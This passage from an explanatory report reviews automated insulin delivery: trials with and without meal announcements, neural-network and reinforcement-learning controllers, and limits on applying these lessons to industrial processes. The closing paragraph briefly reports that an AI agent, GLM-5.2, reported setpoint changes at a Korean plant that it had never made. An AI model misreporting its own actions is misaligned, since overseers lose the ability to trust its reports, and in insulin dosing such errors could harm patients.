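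### Trials with and without meal announcements

In an early randomised comparison, *Comparison Between Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery System (the Artificial Pancreas) and Sensor-Augmented Pump* (2021), 36 adults used automated delivery for 12 days and a pump and sensor without automation for another 12. Automation raised typical time in range from 61% to 69% and cut time below 70 mg/dL from 3.5% to 1.6%. Giving more insulin could have reduced high glucose but would normally have caused more lows, so reducing both requires better timing.

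*Automated basal insulin delivery versus multiple daily injections in type 1 diabetes*, published in December 2025, reports a six-month randomised trial. Among 142 people whose average glucose was already fairly well controlled, those on automated delivery spent 4.8 percentage points less time below 70 mg/dL than those who injected. Some of the people who injected had no continuous sensor, so the algorithm may not account for the whole difference.

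Those systems still depended on the user at mealtimes. In October 2026, a group led by the charity Breakthrough T1D published a definition of a "fully closed-loop" system, one that works without requiring the user to announce meals or exercise. Isaacs (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that such a system must also keep glucose from falling below 54 mg/dL for 1% or more of the time. One class of system has to pass a 30-minute exercise test, which begins at least two hours after the person last ate carbohydrate, to limit insulin on board. In the lunch illustration, more than half of the meal dose would still be active two hours after eating, but exercise sooner after a meal would be a harder test.

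Trials of fully automated delivery have been small. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, describes the first human trial of the MiniMed Vivera algorithm, in which participants announced every meal, then none, then as many as they liked. *Fully closed-loop systems* reports on teenagers who used open-source software at a residential camp. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* covers a trial of the CamAPS HX system in dialysis patients with type 2 diabetes, a condition in which the body responds poorly to insulin.

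| System | Participants | Time in range without announcements | Comparison | Low glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed Vivera | 24 adults, 3 weeks in each mode | 73.8% | 82.3% with every meal announced | 0.2% to 0.3% of the time below 54 in every mode |
| Open-source software | 16 adolescents, 3 days in each mode | About 80% to 83% in all modes | Similar with announcements | 0.7% below 54 on average across the modes |
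| CamAPS HX | 26 adults, 20 days on each treatment | 52.8% | 37.7% with conventional insulin | 0.1% below 70, against 0.2% |

The Vivera participants spent about two fewer hours a day in range when they stopped announcing meals, but no more time at dangerous levels. They had started with unusually good control, at about 83% of the time in range, so the result may not hold for people who find diabetes harder to manage. In the dialysis trial, the only severe low during automated treatment happened while the algorithm was not running. The protocol for a larger trial of the same system, with 244 participants over 26 weeks, had been published by May 2026.

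### Controllers that learn

Most evidence on learned controllers comes from neural networks that closely follow an established algorithm. Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, review AIDANET, which replaces model predictive control with a very small network. On past data, 99% of the network's small doses were within about 0.03 units of the original algorithm's, and none differed when glucose was below 70.

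Six adults used AIDANET for a week at home. Without meal announcements, their glucose was in range 67.7% of the time. With a simplified meal bolus that didn't require counting carbohydrates, time in range was 70.5%. Over the week, their glucose was below 70 mg/dL 1.6% of the time. The researchers designed the study to check safety and feasibility and did no statistical tests, so it can't show which method works better.

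*Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery* describes another small randomised trial, in which a neural network and model predictive control performed almost equally. Time in range was 86.1% with the network and 87.5% with model predictive control, and time below 70 was 1.9% and 1.8%, respectively. The network needed one-sixth of the computation. These trials support using a network to run a proven method on cheaper hardware, but they provide little evidence about a controller that finds its own dosing strategy.

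Reinforcement learning could produce such a strategy, but it has made less progress with patients. Zhao, Chaw and colleagues (2025) say in *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* that safety problems and slow training have hindered its clinical use. Their design adds one safety mechanism to guide the program's choices in advance and another to correct them afterwards. Severe lows did not increase across the seven randomised trials of AI-assisted dosing that Rodrigues and colleagues found, but the trials were mostly small and short, and some of the systems only advised a patient or doctor.

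### Why the success transfers only partly

Insulin delivery shows that a controller can act every few minutes on a process that takes hours to respond, provided it accounts for actions that have not yet taken full effect and stops early. Several features of diabetes make this easier than it would be in many industrial processes.

Researchers have studied how insulin works for decades, and each patient's records help them understand the next patient. Ruan and colleagues could estimate the delay for each person from ordinary home data. By contrast, the operator at Basel had only one body of rock and no earlier injection into it to show how it would respond.

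The pump's pending actions are also all doses of the same drug, so it can add them up as a single number. A chemical plant may have pending changes to temperature, pressure and flow that affect one another, and a simple sum would not represent their combined effect. Even an insulin pump has trouble when something not included in its total, such as exercise, changes the body's response to insulin. Isaacs reports that neural-network systems have reached phase 3 clinical trials, but that how quickly they adapt to day-to-day changes in activity is still uncertain.

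The user can quickly reverse an insulin overdose by eating sugar, without relying on the automated system. The waterworks has no equivalent remedy for water that customers have already drunk. Sugar is a weaker protection at night, when the user may sleep through an alarm, and it fails if low glucose has already made the user too confused to eat.

Finally, most approved algorithms receive only a few kinds of data and can do little except change an insulin dose, and the pump itself records what it delivers. A language-model agent that kept its count of doses in its own notes could make the kind of error GLM-5.2 made at the Korean air-drying plant, where it reported setpoint changes it had never made. Counting a dose that was never delivered would lead the agent to withhold insulin the patient needed, and forgetting a delivered dose would lead it to stack doses.
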